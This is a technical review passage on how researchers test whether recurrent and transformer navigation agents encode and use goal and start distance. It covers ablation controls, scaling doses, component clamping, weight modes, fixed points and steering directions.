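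Transplanting the whole memory avoids that problem. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) started navigation agents with the memory of a run that had already settled on a solution, and the typical time to settle fell from about 250 steps to 50. Randomising the part of the memory most correlated with the task brought it back to 250, but randomising the rest made no difference. This shows that the memory is enough to produce the behaviour, but not which quantity in the memory is responsible.

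### Scaling a unit and setting it to a chosen distance

Scaling a unit tests whether behaviour changes in proportion to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the usual replacements on one scale. Let a be a unit's value now and a' its value at a contrasting moment. Replacing a with v then amounts to a dose of:

```
λ = 2 (m - v) / (a' - a),    where m = (a + a') / 2
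```

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values at the two moments, and -1 swaps in the contrasting value. For the copying unit at 10 m from the goal, with 2.5 m as the contrast, replacing the unit's value with its mean is a dose of about -0.3, and replacing it with zero is a dose of about -1.9, almost twice a full swap. At 2.5 m, with 10 m as the contrast, the same replacements are doses of 0.3 and 1.9. Zeroing the unit therefore reverses its signal far from the goal and exaggerates it near the goal, and averaging over the episode mixes the two effects.

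Ahmad and colleagues intervened at a series of strengths on one or two neurons in each of four language models that judge whether statements are true. A full swap removed 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the right answer. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those counteracted the targeted neurons even in the unmodified model. After an ablation, these 52 seem to start compensating, but they only have less to counteract. The same could happen in a GRU, where units affect each other at every step, so a small drop after removing one unit may understate its contribution.

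The strongest test is to write down what the agent should do, then set the unit to the value it has at a chosen distance. Setting a goal-distance unit to its value near the goal should make the agent stop early, and setting it to its value at 5 m should make the agent walk past the goal. The error should grow with the size of the shift. The Sokoban researchers could make their agent take a chosen action by writing into most groups of path blocks, and Hawes and Nolan could shift where their track agent stopped.

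The predicted effect of changing a start-distance unit depends on the agent. If an agent receives the goal distance only once and uses its start distance to track progress, setting the unit to its 10 m value after 4 m of a straight 10 m run should make the agent stop 6 m short. In a PointNav agent that receives the goal distance at every step, the task gives no basis for predicting the effect of a false start distance. Researchers could still look for effects such as more revisits to places already searched, but they could not determine what the unit encodes from a drop in success alone.

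### Choosing a fair random control

Some parts of a network are fragile, and any disturbance of a given size would do damage there. To measure this, Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced each block of an image classifier with its mean, recorded the change in every channel, and then shuffled those changes among the channels. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed. On 50,000 images, the real and shuffled ablations hurt accuracy almost equally, with an average gap between -0.044 and +0.016 percentage points for the smallest model. In two models built only from attention layers, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more than the shuffled one, so the test can detect lost content.

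The simplest way to match control units to the chosen memory units is by total variance, because when researchers replace each unit's activity with its mean, the average squared change in the memory equals the sum of the units' variances. Ten units with a standard deviation of 0.4 have a total variance of 1.6, while fifty units with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a total of only 0.5. Removing 10 chosen units can therefore change the memory more than removing 50 random ones. A control can also match other properties, such as the size of the outgoing weights. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared equally sized sets of features in a language model. Removing features that both the decoder and the model relied on changed the output far more often than removing random features or features that only the decoder relied on. Units that rank high for some unrelated quantity are also a useful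 control.

One random set of units is not enough, because if six units out of 512 are crucial, a random set of 50 has a 46% chance of containing at least one of them. The test episodes also add noise, since a success rate of 0.88 over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.03.

### Removing units from the PointNav agent

Dwivedi and colleagues removed units by replacing each one's activation with its mean over the training episodes, then let the agent navigate. They used the agent that has the smaller image network and contains units 311 and 406.

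| Units removed | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 random units | Almost no change |
| 50 top units for reachability (whether nearby spots are free to walk on) | Almost no change |
| 50 top units for start distance | Success and SPL close to zero, episodes at the 500-step limit |
| The 6 of those that are also among the top 50 for goal distance | Drastic drop, no figures given |
| The other 44 | Not reported |

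The third row is weaker evidence that the agent uses its start distance than it appears, because replacing units with their means barely changes the ones at the very top of that ranking, which are nearly constant. The collapse must come from the units in the set that vary, and six of them are enough to cause a drastic drop. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that the agent failed because it had lost its information about the distance to the target.

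The six units are on both lists, so removing them cannot by itself show which distance the agent was using. As argued earlier, though, the task and the reward depend on goal distance and not on start distance, and a decoder can compute start distance from goal readings. So the six are probably goal units that also help a decoder estimate start distance.

The episode length fits this explanation, because these episodes ran to the limit, whereas an agent that stopped in the wrong places would have ended them early. In the example of the copying unit, replacing its value with the mean also makes episodes run to the limit, because the unit stays at a middle distance and never reaches its stopping value. However, an agent that had lost the direction to its goal would also wander until it ran out of steps, and the sensor reports direction together with distance. Recording how close the agent came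 to the goal would help tell the two apart, since an agent that only fails to stop should still pass near it.

The missing test is to remove only the other 44 units. Subtracting the effect of removing the six from the effect of removing all 50 can't replace it, because success can't fall below zero and the effects of separate removals rarely sum to the effect of removing the units together. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block singly.

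| Result of removing the other 44 | What would follow |
|---|---|
| No change | The six shared units explain the collapse, and nothing suggests that the agent uses start distance |
| A drop, but no larger than for 44 random units with the same total variance | The agent is sensitive to disturbances of that size |
| A larger drop | The agent uses something in these units, and setting them to chosen values could show whether it is start distance |

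The same test would also be useful on the 44 top goal-distance units that are not shared. If removing them had little effect, the agent's goal distance would depend mainly on the six shared units.

### ObjectNav and the units judged irrelevant

In the better of the two ObjectNav agents, Dwivedi and colleagues chose the units that best predicted whether the target was in view, rather than how far away it was. Removing 10 of them lowered SPL far more than removing 50 random units, which had no significant effect. The success rate began to fall only when they removed more of the chosen units. They suggest that the agent first becomes slower to recognise its target and then, as it loses more units, fails to find it. Removing reachability units lowered SPL less and raised the success rate, perhaps because the agent explored more.

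This comparison is more convincing than the PointNav one because the chosen units belong to one concept and the control set was five times larger. But Dwivedi and colleagues do not mention matching the two sets for variance, so intervening on the 10 units could still have been the larger disturbance. The experiment shows only that the agent needs to detect its target. It does not separate target visibility from goal distance, which are related because a distant object is more often hidden.

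They also removed units that had not ranked as relevant to any concept the agents had learned. The last column is SPL divided by success, which is the average ratio of the shortest path to the path walked in successful episodes.

| Agent | Share of irrelevant units removed | SPL | Success | SPL / success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav | 0% | 0.227 | 0.455 | 0.50 |
| ObjectNav | 25% | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.51 |
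| ObjectNav | 50% | 0.204 | 0.419 | 0.49 |
| PointNav | 0% | 0.714 | 0.879 | 0.81 |
| PointNav | 25% | 0.659 | 0.865 | 0.76 |
| PointNav | 50% | 0.314 | 0.578 | 0.54 |

The ObjectNav agent lost little performance, and its successful routes stayed as direct as before. The PointNav agent lost more than half its SPL, and its successful routes were almost twice as long as the shortest path. Dwivedi and colleagues suspect that these units encode concepts they had not tested. Many of the "irrelevant" units may instead hold copies of the goal's distance or direction, which the trees ignored because they used similar units. The agent would then do well until too few copies were left. The results fit this explanation, because removing the first quarter of the units lowered SPL by 0.055 and removing the second quarter lowered it by another 0.345. If every unit had contributed separately, the two drops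 would have been about the same.

A low rank therefore doesn't make a unit dispensable. The paper's headline claim that removing 10% of the units has no impact holds for randomly chosen units, but removing six well-chosen ones, just over 1% of the memory, did severe damage.

### A false goal in 2018

Four years before iSEE, DeepMind's *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) combined decoding with two kinds of intervention. The researchers first trained a network to track its position from its own movements. Many units in one of its layers became active at the points of a regular hexagonal lattice, as grid cells do in mammals' brains. The researchers then fed this layer's activity, the "grid code", to a second LSTM of 256 units that chose the agent's actions. Whenever the agent reached its goal, the system saved the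 current grid code and supplied it as the goal code from then on.

The test arena was 2.5 m square with an unmarked goal. Each arrival at the goal earned 10 points and moved the agent to a random place, from which it had to return. After the sixth arrival, the researchers replaced the goal code with the code from another place the agent had visited, so they could predict where it would go if it used the code. The agent went straight to the new place and circled there, although it contained no goal. This shows that the goal code is enough to direct the agent. The swap changed both distance and direction, so it does not show whether the agent relied on one or the other.

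Banino and colleagues used linear decoders to recover the distance and direction to the goal from the LSTM that chose the agent's actions. They tested the decoders on 200 episodes, using the first steps after the agent had found the goal and been moved to a new location, when it could not yet have learned a route. The correlation between decoded and true values was higher than in an agent that used units tuned to single places, by 0.17 for distance and 0.22 for direction.

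The next test was whether the agent navigates worse when its internal estimate of distance is less accurate. The supplement reports a correlation of 0.22 between the decoder's error and the accuracy of the next few steps, both for distance (95% interval -0.32 to -0.09) and for direction (-0.38 to -0.15). The minus signs are almost certainly missing from the correlations, because an estimate should lie inside its own interval. Negative correlations would also match the conclusion that larger decoding errors went with less accurate homing. The main article does not print these correlations, so the sign can't be checked there. Even at -0.22, the decoding error accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy, and something else, such as an unfamiliar view, could have worsened both decoding and navigation.

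The last test silenced units in the goal code. To keep the agent from failing outright, the researchers had trained it with a changing random 20% of this code switched off. Silencing the most grid-like quarter of the units gave an average score of 126.1, against 152.5 for a random quarter. As another control, silencing 64 units that were active in several patches but did not form a regular grid gave 151.7. The correlation for decoded distance was 0.38 after the grid lesion and 0.45 after the random one.

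Lesioning patchy units is a better control than lesioning a purely random set, because it rules out the explanation that losing any units tied to several places would have the same effect. The difference is modest, at 2.6 fewer arrivals per 90-second episode, while scores typically varied by about 70 points between episodes. Both control sets also left out units with strong head-direction tuning, and the article doesn't describe doing so for the grid-like set, so some of the gap could come from lost direction signals. The lesions support a role for grid-like units in finding the goal, but none of them isolates a unit that encodes distance.

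### Readable directions and causal directions

The gap between reading a spatial quantity and using it also appears in much larger networks. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) studied ten configurations of models trained on both images and text. Some of the problems describe a series of moves in words and ask whether the moves lead back to the start. The researchers could replay the moves exactly, so they knew the true end point of each of the 250 problems.

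Linear decoders predicted whether the end point lay ahead of the start or behind it with 83% to 90% accuracy, against 67% for always giving the more common answer. They predicted whether the distance from the start was above the median with 66% to 83% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%. In eight of the ten configurations, the direction decoder worked best at the embedding layer, before the network has combined the moves, so it may rely on surface cues in the text. The distance decoder worked best in later layers, which makes it better evidence that the network computes the quantity being decoded.

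To find out what the models use, Zhang and colleagues removed a direction, which is a weighted sum over all the numbers in a layer. If h is the activity and v a vector of length 1, the operation is:

```
h_new = h - α (h · v) v
```

Setting α = 1 removes all activity along v. Their v was the difference between a model's average activity for text and for images. Removing it from one layer of the model Chameleon-7B cut accuracy on the navigation problems by 27.6 points, from 42%, and raised accuracy on logic problems by 5.6 points. The 42% baseline is below chance for a yes-or-no question, so some of the errors may concern the form of the answer. As a control, they removed random directions, each scaled to remove as much activity as the real one. Across the first eight layers, removing the real direction lowered accuracy on navigation by 15.2 points more than on logic. For 20 random directions,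 this difference averaged -1.9 points, and none came close to 15.2.

The directions that mattered in these tests were poor at predicting the end point and the distance from the start, mostly scoring less than three standard deviations above random directions. Conversely, in one part of the model BAGEL, removing a direction that separated navigation from logic problems with 73% accuracy had no selective effect. The mismatch was most striking in the model Emu3. End points could be decoded from it with 90% accuracy, but it answered only 12% to 18% of the same problems correctly.

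These models produce moves only as text and are not navigation agents. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about ranking units by how much they help a decoder, which is how iSEE chose the units to remove. If the distance signal the agent uses lies along a different combination of units from the one the trees found, removing the top-ranked units will miss part of that signal and take out some units the agent never needed.

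## Single units against patterns across many units

A memory can hold a distance exactly without any one unit standing for it. Suppose two distances, a and b, vary independently and have equal variance, and two units store them like this:

```
unit 1 = (a + b) / √2          a = (unit 1 + unit 2) / √2
unit 2 = (a - b) / √2          b = (unit 1 - unit 2) / √2
```

A real GRU unit would hold a scaled-down version to stay between -1 and 1, but that makes no difference here. Each unit's correlation with each distance has an absolute value of 0.71, so each unit alone explains half the variance of a and half the variance of b. A search for the unit that encodes a would find two equally good candidates, and both would fit b just as well. The formulas on the right, however, recover both distances exactly.

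Experiments on single units have the same problem. Suppose a is 2 m and b is 6 m in the current episode, and a is 8 m and b is 1 m in another. The table shows what the memory holds after a researcher copies something into it from the other episode.

| Copied from the other episode | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.66 | -2.83 | 2 m | 6 m |
| Unit 1 | 6.36 | -2.83 | 2.5 m | 6.5 m |
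| Unit 2 | 5.66 | 4.95 | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| The sum of the two units | 9.90 | 1.41 | 8 m | 6 m |

Copying either unit from another episode changes both distances, but sets neither to its value in that episode. Copying the sum of the two units while keeping their difference replaces a and leaves b unchanged. The agent's action layer could easily recover a, because it already takes weighted sums and only needs a weight of 0.71 on each unit.

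### When to expect one unit per distance

One reason a GRU might store some quantities in separate units is that each unit has its own gate. Suppose an agent has to remember the initial goal distance D for the whole episode while updating the current distance R_t at every step. A unit that holds only D can keep its gate closed. If two units hold mixtures of D and R_t, both gates have to open at every step, and the network has to rebuild D through the tanh each time, so small errors add up. Start distance and goal distance both change as the agent moves, so separate gates don't offer this advantage for them.

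Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, proved when encoding different variables in separate units keeps a network's activity and weights as small as possible. Their proof covers linear networks that reproduce their inputs and whose units can't go below zero. Whether separate units are best depends on which combinations of the variables' values occur together.

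A unit that can't go below zero needs a constant that lifts its lowest value to zero, and a larger constant uses more energy. Suppose two uncorrelated distances each run from 0 to 10 m and average 5 m, and units encode them relative to their averages. Two separate units need a constant of 5 each, which uses 5² + 5² = 50 units of energy. One unit that adds the distances needs a constant of 10 if both can be zero at once, which uses 100, so separate units use less energy. If the sum never falls below 4 m, the constant drops to 6 and the energy to 36, so the combined unit uses less.

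Start distance and goal distance behave like the pair in the last case. An agent can't be at its start and its goal at once, so the sum R_a + R_t is never less than the start-to-goal distance D. With the numbers above, mixing becomes more efficient once every goal is more than about 2.9 m from the start. The two distances are also negatively correlated on fairly direct runs, which favours mixing further.

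The trend held in nonlinear networks. Dorrell and colleagues trained one to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Removing corner combinations from the training data made units mix the two answers, but removing the diagonal did not. Without the limits on sign and energy, the units did not separate even when the two answers were independent. GRU units can go negative, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not penalise activity, so this theory gives no reason to expect a navigation agent to have units that each encode a single distance.

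### Principal components and what it means to clamp one

If units mix quantities, researchers can look for directions instead, the weighted sums over all units introduced earlier. With v for the weights, scaled to length 1, h for the memory and μ for its average, the position of the memory along v is:

```
z = (h - μ) · v
```

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which z varies most, called the first principal component or PC1. PC2 is the direction of greatest variation among those perpendicular to PC1, and so on until there are as many components as units. If the distance a in the two-unit example has a variance of 4 and b has a variance of 1, PC1 gives both units a weight of 0.71, so z differs from a only in its average, and PC2 gives b in the same way.

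If a and b have equal variance, as they did at first, PCA can't find them, because the memory varies equally in every direction and any perpendicular pair of directions could be the components. PCA finds directions of large variation without using the distances, so researchers still have to check what each component tracks.

To clamp a component is to hold z at a chosen value c while the other components vary freely:

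```
h_new = h + (c - z) v
```

Suppose the two units are 3 and 1 above their averages and v is (0.71, 0.71). Then z is 2.83, and clamping it to 0 lowers both units by 2, leaving one 1 above its average and the other 1 below. The difference between them, which encodes b, is still 2. In a memory of 512 units, clamping one component usually changes many units slightly, whereas ablation changes one unit completely.

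### Two components that track a location

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, by Hawes and Nolan, centres on this clamp. Their simulated track is 200 units long, with a reward zone between 95 and 105 that is unmarked on half the trials. The agent can only stop or go, and each go moves it forward at a random speed. It receives its speed as an input but not its position, so on unmarked trials it has to add up its movements. A correct stop earns 20 points, and an unnecessary one loses 0.2.

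Of the 162 trained models (54 designs with three random seeds each), about half reached 95% of the possible reward. Most of the detailed results come from one representative agent, a recurrent network without gates that has 512 units whose activity can't go below zero. The main clamping results were similar across 92 successful models.

The first two principal components together traced a loop that mapped onto places along the track, and they were enough to decode the agent's location. Most single units responded to a mixture of location and speed. The units that contributed most to the two components ramped up or down along the track, with very different slopes and starting points.

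Clamping showed how much of the memory the agent needed.

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Keep only the first 4 components | Still tracks location, stops less accurately |
| Keep the first 15 | Over 99% of rewards at the speeds used in training |
| Keep more than 35 | Over 99% of rewards at new speeds as well |
| Clamp PC1, PC2 or PC4 | Disrupts both the task and location decoding |
| Clamp PC3, which carries speed | Matters only at new speeds |
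| Clamp PC6, 4.1% of the variance | Performance on unmarked trials falls by 93% |

With PC6 clamped, location was still easy to decode, but the agent could no longer do the task. This suggests that a component's importance should not be judged by its size. Activity stayed within its usual range, so the clamp had not simply pushed the network into an abnormal state. Raising all the recurrent weights by 10% pushed activity far outside that range, and the agent earned only 12.8% of its reward.

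Hawes and Nolan then held PC1 and PC2 at the values they normally have at a chosen place. The agent never stopped when the values came from far from the reward zone, and it stopped all along the track when they came from the zone or just before it. Even on marked trials, it responded to the marker only when the values came from places near the zone. This is the test recommended earlier for a distance unit, which is to write in a value and predict what the agent will do. The test worked, but it controlled only whether the agent stopped, because holding the components fixed leaves no changing estimate that could make the agent stop at one place and not another.

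The experiment can't show whether the code is for distance from the start or distance to the goal. The track always starts at 0 and the reward zone is always around 100, so before the zone the two distances add up to about 100, and location, start distance and goal distance carry the same information. The two-dimensional version has a fixed start and five possible reward zones, but the analysis used only one of them.

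### Small sets of units with large effects

The same study also contains the best evidence for looking at single units, the ranking by silencing described earlier. Hawes and Nolan define a unit's displacement score as the distance that silencing it moves the most likely stopping place. If the place moved from 100 to 112, the score was 12. They measured it with precomputed inputs at a constant speed of 1, so that random speeds couldn't blur the result. Silencing only a unit's signals to the rest of the memory matters, because otherwise a unit that only sends signals to the stop action would seem to help the agent track its location.

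A unit's correlation with location poorly predicted its displacement score, and even units with similar activity differed in their effect. One test of this took the 16 units most correlated with location and silenced either the 8 with the higher displacement scores or the 8 with the lower ones.

The scaling test multiplied the chosen units' activity by a constant, such as 0.3 or 2.25, and recorded where the agent first stopped. Scaling eight of the 512 units was enough to shift this stopping point when those units had high displacement scores.

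A few units can strongly affect an agent even when its memory's code is spread over hundreds. A unit's influence depends on its outgoing weights, while its correlation with location depends on its incoming weights. The six units whose ablation disabled the iSEE agent fit this pattern, as do the grid-like units that DeepMind's researchers lesioned.

High influence doesn't show what a unit encodes. A unit that carried only speed could have a high displacement score, because an agent that overestimates its speed also overestimates how far it has walked. Clean spatial tuning is just as ambiguous. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) reports units resembling the brain's place, border and head-direction cells in networks that had learned only to recognise objects. To call a unit a distance unit, a researcher needs evidence of both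 influence and tuning, as well as the prediction test.

### Why two components were not enough

Components describe the activity of a network. To see what produces it, Hawes and Nolan split the matrix of recurrent weights into 512 simple pieces called modes, using singular value decomposition:

```
W = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + ... + s_512 u_512 v_512ᵀ
```

Mode k takes the memory's component along v_k, multiplies it by the strength s_k, and adds that much of the pattern u_k to the next memory. The two strongest modes were on average 5.2 times as strong as the average of the rest, and their patterns u_1 and u_2 pointed in nearly the same directions as PC1 and PC2. Their activity varied with location and contained almost no information about speed.

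A network rebuilt from the first 5 modes earned over 75% of the reward at the speeds used in training, although it stopped too often after the reward zone. Earning over 99% required at least 224 modes. At half the usual speed, a network with 128 modes earned no reward on unmarked trials. In the two-dimensional task, 64 modes were enough for full reward, but the agent took less efficient routes and its location was harder to decode.

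The weak modes correct errors. The researchers moved the agent at a constant speed, then changed the speed for a single step. The location signal in modes 1 and 2 overshot or undershot even in the full network, but it was correct one step later. When they cut the network down to 2 modes just before that next step, the error remained. Removing the signals the weak modes send to mode 1 or mode 2 reduced reward on unmarked trials to zero, while removing the signals the weak modes receive had almost no effect.

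So the two strongest modes hold the estimate, and hundreds of weak ones keep it accurate when the speed is unusual. An analysis of only the two main components would describe the estimate correctly but leave out the weak modes that make it reliable. A similar reliance on weak modes may be another reason why removing supposedly irrelevant units from the iSEE PointNav agent did so much damage.

### An evolved network with no visible place units

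In *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, Zou, Scott and colleagues (2021) found that single memory units looked useless. Their simulated robot had to visit four rewards in a maze of T-junctions without repeating a route. It had a small camera, proximity sensors, an accelerometer and a recurrent layer of 50 units. They trained it with an evolutionary algorithm rather than reinforcement learning, keeping, combining and mutating the best of 50 sets of weights over 200 generations.

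Plotted one at a time, the 50 units did not seem to carry place information. Some were nearly always active, some were silent and some oscillated. To test the units together, the maze was divided into 110 bins of 8 by 10 cm, and each unit's activity in each bin was averaged over 15 runs. This gave every bin a typical pattern of 50 numbers, one per unit. In five further runs, each observed pattern was assigned to the bin with the closest typical pattern. This identified the exact bin in 58% of cases, compared with less than 1% expected from guessing.

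The contrast is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because Zou and colleagues judged the single units by eye and the population with a decoder. A fair comparison would run the same decoder on one unit, then on two, and so on. The average error was 3.1 bins, or about 25 cm. If that average includes the locations decoded exactly, the wrong answers were off by more than half a metre on average, in a maze 1.6 m wide. Errors that large could occur if the decoder confused corridors that look alike. There was also no untrained network for comparison, and some of the location information could have come from the camera image.

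On the first corridor, the same patterns also predicted which of four routes the robot would take, with 41% accuracy against 25% by chance. On the way back, they did not show which of two routes the robot had just taken. The robot must keep some record of that route to avoid repeating it, so decoding the whole population can miss information the agent uses, just as decoding single units can.

### What iSEE leaves open

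Dwivedi and colleagues list studying neurons one at a time as one limitation of their work, and leave properties that several neurons encode together to future research. Their method therefore can't test whether the decoder combined the odd start unit, 311, with a goal-distance unit such as 406. SHAP doesn't help either, because it splits the credit for a joint effect between the units.

They chose boosted trees partly because trees don't require a concept to be a weighted sum of units. However, trees rank units without giving a direction. A linear decoder of start distance, if it worked, would give 512 weights that a researcher could clamp or swap. Comparing those weights with the ones for goal distance would show how far the two codes overlap. A unit that ranks high for both distances, such as 406, could be a mixture like those in the two-unit example, or a pure goal unit that the decoder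 uses to work out start distance.

*Distributed alignment search*, described in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such directions by their effect on behaviour. The researcher writes down a simple model of the task with a named variable, such as goal distance. The method then learns a rotation of the memory's axes while the network stays frozen. It searches for the rotation under which swapping one part of the rotated memory between two episodes changes the network's output as the simple model predicts. In the two-unit example, the right rotation is 45 degrees, and the last row of the first table shows the swap. Swapping a single unit is often the special case with no rotation (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

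The simple model is easy to write down for goal distance in a PointNav agent, because an agent that represents the goal as 0.1 m away should stop. The search is harder for start distance because, as described earlier, the task gives no basis for predicting how a false value should affect the agent's behavior.

### Fixed points

Fixed-point analysis needs no named quantity at all. A fixed point is a state of the memory that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays the same. Close to it, a small deviation Δ follows a simple rule:

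```
Δ_next ≈ J Δ
```

J is a matrix calculated from the network's weights at that point. Along certain directions, J only multiplies the deviation by a number λ. After ten steps, the memory has lost almost all of the deviation if λ is 0.5, but still keeps about 90% of it if λ is 0.99. The number of directions with λ close to 1 shows how many separate things the memory can retain for a long time, but not what they are.

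In the track agent of Hawes and Nolan, the fixed points formed a line while the agent stood still, with one point for each place, so the memory could hold the agent's location throughout the stop. While the agent moved, a single fixed point ahead of its current location drew the memory forward. A model trained without zero speeds lost its location when it stopped, which suggests that the line appears only if training requires it.

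A realistic agent was harder to interpret. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* (2021) studied an ObjectNav agent with several GRUs, each trained on its own side task. The researchers sampled 50 fixed points per GRU and counted the directions that lasted more than 10 steps. Across different versions of the agent, the GRU that had to predict how much new ground the agent would cover had the most of these directions. But the fixed points had too many dimensions to form a recognisable shape such as a line or ring. Using linear decoders, the researchers also found little evidence that the memory represented distance to the goal, although it did represent elapsed time and the largest view of the target so far.

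### Directions in vision-language navigators

Many navigation agents in 2026 use transformers instead of GRUs. These models are pretrained on images and text and then trained to follow written instructions such as "go through the dining room and wait outside". One layer can have 18,944 neurons, so researchers more often work with groups of neurons or directions in the activations than with single neurons.

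Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, tried both. Each neuron in these layers adds a fixed pattern to the activations that makes some words more likely. They clamped the neurons whose patterns favour words such as "forward" or "left". Raising the "forward" neurons and lowering the "turn" neurons increased forward moves by 3.2% and cut left turns by 19.3%, but cut right turns by only 0.8%. Raising "left" and lowering "right" increased left turns by 7.8%. The effects are uneven, and the test covered five episodes and had no random neurons for comparison. It is surprising that the effects appear at all, because this model gives its directions as arrow symbols and a separate network produces the movements.

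The second method steers along a direction:

```
d = average activity in case A - average activity in case B
h_new = h + α d
```

Here A was a model writing out its reasoning before it moved, and B was the same model acting directly. The model reasoned in 12% of decisions with its usual camera, but in only 3% with a low fisheye camera like the one on the researchers' robot. Adding d raised that rate to 20% at α = 0.5, 55% at α = 1 and 100% at α = 4, while random directions left it at 3% or less.

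On the real robot, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. An operator switched on the steering only after the unmodified model had failed, so the higher figure includes the original successes. The percentages fit 16 successes in 43 trials, followed by 16 recoveries from 27 failures. Makowski and colleagues did not report how often the robot recovers on a second attempt without steering, so it is uncertain how much the direction itself contributed. The direction controls whether the model reasons, which is unrelated to distance.

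The nearest thing to a goal-distance signal in these models is progress through the instruction. Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Verify then Steer*, measured it from attention, the weights a transformer gives to each part of its input. With K parts in the instruction and a share p_j of the attention on part j, their pointer is:

```
pointer = sum over j of  p_j × (j - 1) / (K - 1)
```

If a four-part instruction gets shares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the pointer is 0.87, near the end of the instruction. The pointer and the distance covered toward the goal rose together on successful runs but diverged on 100 failed runs. When the pointer was at least 0.95, successful runs had covered 80% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 18% for failed runs. A researcher who recorded only successful runs could have mistaken the pointer for a goal-distance signal.

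Hou and colleagues pushed the pointer back by deleting the oldest images from the model's history. Deleting all of them moved it back by 0.655 and changed every decision to stop into a movement. Deleting 40% moved it back by only 0.026 but still changed 60% of the stops. A shift that small is unlikely to account for so many changed decisions, so deleting the images probably affected the decisions in other ways too.

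*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a direct code for distance, in two parts, in a model that controls a robot arm to pick up objects. The researchers fitted one linear decoder for distances under 15 cm and another for 15 to 70 cm. The two decoders used almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine of 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. The same procedure gave a cosine of 0.92 on artificial data with a single distance direction. Erasing 32 far-range directions reduced the far decoder's R² from 0.84 to nearly zero, while the near decoder still scored 0.71.

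The proposed explanation is that the arm needs only a rough distance while it approaches but one accurate to about a centimetre when it grasps, and a single direction may not be able to encode both. A PointNav agent has a similar problem, as noted earlier. Erasing directions shows that the two codes are separate, but it doesn't show that the arm uses either of them to move.

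## What distance units show about an agent's spatial representation

Suppose a unit tracks distance to the goal even on winding paths, and the agent stops early when researchers set the unit to the value it normally has near the goal. The agent then uses a signal for goal distance, but that signal could be a copy of a sensor reading, part of a vector that steers the agent to its goal, or part of a map, meaning a record of the surroundings that helps the agent find routes it has not yet taken.

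### Sensor copy, goal vector or map

A sensor copy holds only what is in the current reading. A goal vector holds the distance and direction to one place, and the agent may have to update it from its own movements. The two can overlap, because a PointNav agent that reads its goal distance at every step can steer by a copy of that reading. A map also holds information about places other than the agent's position and its goal, such as where the walls are.

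Even two perfect distance units would not make a map, because the same two distances can fit more than one position. In the earlier floor plan, with the start at (0, 0) and the goal at (6, 8), a start distance of 6 m and a goal distance of 8 m fit both (6, 0) and its mirror image across the line from start to goal, (-1.68, 5.76). The distance to a third place off that line would settle the agent's position, but would give no information about the walls.

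The table shows what each kind of signal predicts.

| Test | Sensor copy | Goal vector kept in memory | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the goal reading midway | Distance disappears within a few steps | Distance keeps changing as the agent moves, with growing error | Layout of the building remains |
| Move the goal while the agent stands still | Follows the new reading | Changes to the new distance | Layout stays the same |
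| Give the memory to a second agent that already receives the goal's position | No benefit | No benefit | Shorter routes |
| Look in an untrained network | Probably present | Absent | Absent |

In the false-goal test by Banino and colleagues, the agent went to the location encoded by the substituted goal code. This result is consistent with the agent following a goal vector, which it could have done in an open arena without a map.

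The simplest evidence that an agent's memory is not just a copy of its sensor input is that it holds information the sensors no longer provide. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) trained an LSTM agent to fly a simulated drone among other aircraft. Linear decoders recovered the drone's position from the agent's memory with scores of 0.80 to 0.86, and its distance to the nearest aircraft with a score of 0.72. Both could be copied from the current observation. But the memory also held information that was no longer in that observation, and an agent without memory failed to reach the hardest setting, which had ten other aircraft.

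### Blind agents and the layout of a building

The strongest evidence that an agent can learn to build a map comes from Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents, which have no camera but know their own position and the goal's. The simulator adds up their movements, so they do not have to integrate their own path. They can detect a wall only by walking into it.

The memory is a three-layer LSTM. Each layer has 512 hidden values and 512 cell values, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The agents trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings, rewarded for progress and arrival but not for mapping. The test covered 1,008 episodes in 18 buildings that the agents had never entered.

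| Agent | Success (%) | SPL (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1 | 62.9 |
| Blind agent without memory | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Wall-following rule with a hint | 100 | 46.0 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0 | 83.0 |

The wall-following rule heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall. It gets a hint about whether left or right is better, while the blind agent has to guess. The blind agent also spends most of an episode near walls, but it takes more direct routes than the rule.

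Agents show this habit only when they don't know the building. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single building with fixed coordinates, it learned the shortest paths, with an SPL of 99, but failed every episode in a new building. The usual agents need a long memory. Their performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 m of walking.

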